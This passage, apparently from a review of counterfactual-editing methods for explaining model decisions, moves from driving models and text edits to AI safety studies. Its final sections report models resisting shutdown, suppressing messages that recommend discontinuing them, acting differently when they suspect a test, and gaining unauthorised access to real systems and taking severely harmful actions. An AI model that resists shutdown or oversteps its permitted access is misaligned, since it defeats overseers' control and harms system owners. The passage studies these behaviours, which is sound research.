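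### Plans that nobody drives

All these tests are *open-loop*, meaning that the car never drives the changed plan. The policy receives a recorded image and outputs a plan, which the program compares with the pedestrian's recorded path. On the road, a policy would replan long before the 2.5 seconds were over. Even if its plan runs through a pedestrian two seconds away, it might still brake when she is closer and avoid a collision.

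The pedestrians cannot react either. They walked in front of a real car that was usually standing still, and they might have waited if it had been approaching at 8 m/s, so some of the 787 conflicts would probably never happen in practice.

Open-loop tests can also make a policy look better than it is. Network A predicts the driver's braking well while a human is driving and turning on the brake light. Its fault becomes obvious only in a *closed-loop* test, in which the policy's own actions determine what it sees next.

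*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes closed-loop edits in a learned traffic simulator. It finds the road user whose behaviour keeps a scene safe, such as a driver who is giving way, and steers that road user towards a conflict. The simulator then advances the scene step by step, and the other road users react. Over long simulations, this caused collisions in 22.7% of scenes, compared with 12.3% for the best earlier method. The aim is to produce dangerous situations for testing, so a collision shows what one person's behaviour could lead to, but not which feature a policy's decision depended on.

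### Stated reasons and planned paths

Vision-language-action models write about the scene before they plan, but that text may not be the reason for the plan. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared what 13 models, ten of them built for driving, said about the causes in a scene with the trajectories they planned. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. For 1,000 of the questions, it also has a reference trajectory that fits the changed scene.

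The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, while guessing would give 45.8%. Across the 13 models, accuracy had almost no correlation with trajectory error on the unchanged scenes ($r=-0.1$). Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled. But with so few models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. A correlation across models also can't show whether any one model's plan depends on its own reasoning.

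The changed scenes are more informative. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest error on the real scenes, 0.68 m, but its error rose to 2.90 m when the question described an intervention such as the light turning red. Some models' plans swerved wildly and others did not change. However, Chembu and colleagues described the change only in words, without editing the images. If the question describes a red light while the images show a green one, the model has contradictory input, and following the images is not obviously wrong. The reference trajectories also come from a language model working with collision checks, so each is only one reasonable answer.

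Editing the reasoning is a more direct test. In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory did not change. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) got a different result for the same model in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Over 349 recorded driving events, rewriting the model's stated decision moved the trajectory by 0.64 m more on average than paraphrasing it did. This is stronger evidence than a single scene, and the paraphrase controls for the effect of changing the words.

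Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak because blanking the cameras moved the trajectory by 3.28 m, five times as far as changing one sentence did. That is a harsh standard, since blanking the cameras removes all camera input. The evidence is clearer for AutoVLA, where the presence of some text mattered more than its content. On the same events, deleting its reasoning moved the trajectory by 0.67 m more than a paraphrase did, while rewriting the decision moved it by only 0.26 m more.

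Manalu and colleagues also removed the object that a model had named as the reason for its decision, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasoning never treated the removed object as still there. The new trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new reasoning, but they give only examples of this, not a rate.

In the unedited scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the side it had named, left or right, in only 71 of 155 cases. This may overstate the mismatch, because the model often writes that it will "nudge" to one side, and a car that nudges right on a road that bends left still ends up on the left. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 nuScenes cases, even though rewriting its reasoning had little effect. Its reasoning and trajectory probably agree because both depend on the same images and driving instructions.

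## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent reads instructions, emails, files and the output of other programs as text, and acts by writing commands. Changing that text can test what an action depended on, without an image generator. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) divides an agent's work into the user's request, the agent's actions, the environment's response and the agent's report to the user. It allows edits only to the request, chosen from a set suited to the task. Everything after the request then has to run again, because the agent may take different actions and the environment's original response may no longer apply.

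### Small changes of wording and of meaning

Researchers usually measure an edit to a text by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace. This can be a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, discuss the question of where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, to which the answer is a drawer. Deleting "not" and replacing "clean" with "dirty" each have a distance of 1, but the first edit changes the answer to the bed and the second changes it to the laundry hamper.

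Other changes of meaning require replacing several words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. Swapping their genders takes four replacements, a noun and a pronoun for each candidate. Replacing only the nouns would be a smaller edit, but the text would then call a woman "he". *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) rejects edit distance as a measure of quality for long texts because removing every reference to a person's identity often takes many edits.

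Fluency is part of coherence in text, and researchers estimate it by how well a language model can predict each word from the rest. But a fluent text can still make little sense. In an example from Ross and colleagues' paper, a letter-writer hopes that Ann will visit in two weeks and promises to meet her at the train station. In the edited letter, the writer promises to meet her "at your home on foot", and the model's answer about how Ann will travel changes from train to foot. Each sentence reads naturally, but a host would not normally walk to a visitor's own home to collect her.

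An agent's prompt can contain dozens of documents that have to be consistent with one another. Suppose one email announces that the company will replace the agent on Friday. If an engineer deletes that email but leaves a reply thanking the manager for the announcement, the agent can still infer that it will be replaced, and may also detect that an email is missing.

### From filling gaps to rewriting

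MiCE, a method from Ross and colleagues, edits text by hiding words and filling the gaps. It uses the gradients of the classifier under study to find the words that most affect the classifier's output, hides them, and trains a second model, the editor, to restore them when given the label. To turn a negative film review into a positive one, MiCE hides part of the review, gives the editor the label "positive", and runs the classifier on each filled-in version. It uses binary search to look for the smallest share of words it can hide and still change the classifier's decision.

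On film reviews, MiCE changed the classifier's decision every time and altered 17% of the words on average. On multiple-choice reading questions, it succeeded in 91.5% of cases and altered 33% of the words. For a review of 230 words, 17% is about 40 words, which still leaves a reader with many possible reasons for the changed decision. The search also stops at the first success, without checking whether it could restore some of the original words and keep the new decision.

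Researchers now often use a second language model to rewrite the text, which requires no gradients. However, the rewriter can change more than they asked, or less. Reber and colleagues found that their rewriter sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. When they had it change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the final version had the words "annoyingly" and "frustratingly" added.

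Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o as their editor. They judged its work good in general, but published some of its mistakes:

| Requested edit | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Swap the races of a Black man and a White woman | It swapped their genders too |
| Remove a patient's gender | It deleted "man" but left "he" |
| Remove an ultrasound result | The question still asked about the mass that the ultrasound had found |

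An edit that changes both race and gender is confounded, since either could cause a new answer. An edit that leaves other cues to the original gender in the text could make gender seem irrelevant when the model can still infer it. If an edit makes the question incoherent, the model might answer differently only for that reason.

### From a changed answer to a changed rate

Because language models usually sample their answers, researchers run each version of a prompt many times and compare how often a decision occurs. In the nursing example, GPT-3.5 chose the 26-year-old in 74% of 100 runs when the text described a woman, and in 30% when it described a man. If $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of runs of each version, the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference is

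$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)+\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n}}$$

The fall is 44 percentage points, plus or minus 12, with 100 runs of each version. With 30 runs of each, the margin would be 23 points, which is small enough to establish a fall of 44 points but not one of 15.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a program that automates such experiments. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt and flags unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then tries 5 to 15 edits of the prompt, with 30 new responses for each, and writes an explanation. In one case, misleading parameter names caused a model to make a coding error, so renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

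Trying many edits increases the risk of a false discovery. If ten edits have no effect, the chance that at least one exceeds its 95% margin can be as high as 40%, so any edit that appears to work needs to be retested with new runs. In CHIVE, a separate judge reviews the experiments, but Karvonen and colleagues still rely on the measured changes and don't treat the written explanations as ground truth.

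Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, argue against measuring effects in percentage points. A rise from 1% to 5% and one from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 5.2 and the second by only 1.2. The odds ratio better shows how strongly an edit influences a model, although the two rises are equally bad for someone counting harmful actions.

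### Stated reasons and measured effects

In the nursing example, GPT-3.5's explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. Matton and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general test. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes versions that replace or remove each one. The effect of a concept is the average divergence between the model's answers to the edited and original questions:

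$$\mathrm{CE}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x'_i)\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ are the edited versions and $Y$ is the answer. For swapping the genders, the formula gives $0.70\ln(0.70/0.26)+0.30\ln(0.30/0.74)\approx0.42$. The program also records how often the explanations present each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two quantities across its concepts, so it is high if the model mostly mentions the concepts that influenced its answer.

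The experiments tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question. Because 50 responses give noisy estimates, a statistical model pooled information across questions, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

| Model | Stereotype questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
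|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 explained its answers to the stereotype questions more faithfully than the two newer models did, but the intervals overlap too much for that ranking to be reliable.

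The individual cases are more convincing. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale, and the model has to say which is "generally incompetent". All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models cited the question's ambiguity. When the editor removed the references to wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had therefore affected their answers. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which is plausible, but editing the question can't show how the models acquired this behaviour.

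The score can mislead because a correlation doesn't reflect the size of the effects. For GPT-4o on this question, wealth had an effect of 0.64 and the other two concepts each had an effect of 0.03. If the effect of wealth had been 0.04, the simple correlation would still have been −0.5. For Claude, all three effects round to 0.03, yet its score was 0.45.

A stated reason can also be genuine even if removing it changes little. On one medical question, Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. But the answer may be overdetermined, because other details in the question may imply the same diagnosis. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest editing several at once. It is harder to explain why Claude never mentioned that the patient was alert and oriented, although removing this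 detail had the largest effect of any concept (0.32).

### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

A simpler approach is to ask the model what would have changed its answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested whether such explanations were consistent with the model's behaviour and found that the results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation.

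In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also measured whether the edits were minimal. They built three prediction tasks, about income, house prices and heart disease, each with two to four features and between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. Seven language models made a prediction for every input, so the researchers knew the smallest edit that would change each prediction. They then asked the models for an edit and tested it in a new conversation, so that the first answer could not influence the second.

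When the request did not mention size, the edits usually changed the model's prediction but were far larger than necessary. Edits by OpenAI's o3 changed its prediction every time, but they overshot the smallest effective edit by 16% of the maximum possible distance on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When asked for a house it would price above $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest one allowed, with the maximum number of floors, bathrooms and bedrooms, in 46% of cases. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of edits were exactly minimal.

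When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, the models often changed the input too little to alter the decision. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The share of exactly minimal edits rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. The valid edits were close to minimal, partly because a small edit works only when the input is already near the decision boundary.

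Mayne and colleagues found the same conflict between validity and minimality with other distance measures and with 20 wordings of the request. When they reworded one model's income task in 50 ways, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording, so randomness in the predictions doesn't explain the conflict.

These models had to answer without testing their edits. A program that tested each suggested edit and asked for another would probably do better, but the evidence would come from the tests rather than the model's self-knowledge. Training may improve that self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of CHIVE's experiments, and both became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, even though the training data contained no such hints.

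### Why models appeared to resist shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported that some agents interfered with a shutdown mechanism. The agents were working through maths problems when a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. One hypothesis is that the models had a drive to preserve themselves. Another is that they were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which instruction took priority.

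To distinguish between these explanations, a team at Google DeepMind edited the instructions in a similar environment. It ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version and counted how often the model complied immediately.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
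| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No special instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The model did not necessarily sabotage the mechanism in the other 93% of runs, because the team counted any other action as non-compliance, including an attempt by the model to save its work. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

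The last row is the best evidence against a strong survival drive. A model with such a drive would have had the same reason to resist after the task as during it, and here it had no instruction to put shutdown first. The fourth row is weaker evidence because the team raised the stakes only after adding an instruction that had already brought compliance to 100%. That instruction could have hidden a mild preference for survival. Adding the replacement warning to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

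The priority instruction was also a slightly confounded edit, because it included a clarification that the model should keep requesting problems. This was added because the model had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, which counted as a failure. The clarification may explain some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always end it, even when they gave shutdown priority over any other instruction. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than the team's own. Two instructions with nearly the same meaning can therefore have different effects, and one successful wording doesn't show that ambiguity was the whole cause. Palisade's 2026 paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen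 models and more than 100,000 trials. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which an application's developer normally writes, than when it was in the user's message.

Critics of the Google DeepMind analysis also objected that the experiments identify the model's motive more accurately but don't remove the concern. They argued that a model may resist shutdown because being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task. Theorists of AI risk have long expected this of any system that pursues a goal, whether or not it values survival for its own sake. The team replies that if a clear instruction reliably overrides the behaviour, it is a much easier problem than a goal that the model brings to every situation. That reply depends on people foreseeing each conflict and writing the right instruction for it.

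### Finding what triggers a harmful action

Later work treats the shutdown case as an example of a general problem. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, uses six environments to practise separating bad intent from innocent causes such as confusion. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a write-up of related investigations, recommends reading the model's reasoning to form hypotheses and calls careful edits to the prompt or environment by far the most effective method.

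Harmful actions are often rare, so researchers tend to adjust an environment until one appears. Suppose an engineer writes 20 versions of a scenario, each with a true harmful-action rate of 5%, and runs each version 20 times. There is a 79% chance that at least one version will produce the action three or more times, an apparent rate of 15% or higher. If she then removes a threat from that version and reruns it, the observed rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect.

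She can correct for this by rerunning the original version too. But if she adjusted the wording until the action appeared with the threat present, almost any later change might make the action disappear. Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore tested each adjustment on a random mix of versions with and without the threat.

Their main experiment varied 12 factors independently in 11 environments, with 23 models and 628,653 samples. They looked for unsanctioned behaviour, such as an assistant suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing it. Six factors were strategic, meaning that they affected whether such behaviour would serve a goal. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and direct instructions about how to behave. The researchers estimated all the effects together with a logistic regression:

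$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+c_1(F_1)+\dots+c_{12}(F_{12})$$

Here $p$ is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, $b$ is a baseline and $c_i$ is the effect of factor $F_i$. The formula adds up separate effects, so it leaves out interactions between factors.

Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the regression explained. Giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, had the most consistent effects. Where either made a significant difference, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Whether the behaviour would achieve its purpose made little difference. This is some evidence against calculated scheming, although the researchers admit that their cues about whether the behaviour would work were subtle.

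It is also hard to infer a model's motive from the size of an effect. Conflict had an especially large effect on recent Claude models in an environment where the user asked for an urgent email about buying computer chips. In the transcripts, the models often failed to send the email because they first asked the user for clarification, which Järviniemi and colleagues consider a possibly harmless explanation.

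### Signs of being tested

All these experiments use artificial settings, and a model may behave differently if it recognises one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance using the internal activity of each of six models. The information is therefore available inside the models, but this doesn't show that it affects their behaviour. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that test-like wording can make answers longer, more cautious and more strictly formatted without necessarily improving them.

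Among other factors, Järviniemi and colleagues varied the label that models had to put around their reasoning. One label, "scratchpad reasoning", is common in published safety tests, and using it slightly changed the behaviour of the most capable models. Editing a label is useful here because it changes a sign of testing without changing the situation. Adding a conflict of goals changes both, and in the Claude 4.5 models it raised the odds of remarks about being tested by up to a factor of two. Part of its effect on behaviour could therefore come from the models' suspicion that they were being tested.

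In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an analysis of incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The company took the record of an incident, edited the evidence at a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times.

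In the most serious case, stronger signs that the systems were real changed what Claude Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. At one point, they raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from continuing its original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of continuations. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was real, but it attacked much less often when the edited record suggested that nobody had authorised the attack.

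The position of an edit mattered too. When a reminder of the permitted targets came last in the record, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time. When the same reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. An engineer who tried only the earlier position could badly underestimate the reminder's effect.

These continuations start from a record that includes the model's earlier conduct, so some of the later harm may come from the model continuing its earlier behavior. Anthropic therefore also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran it from the start. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems may be different.
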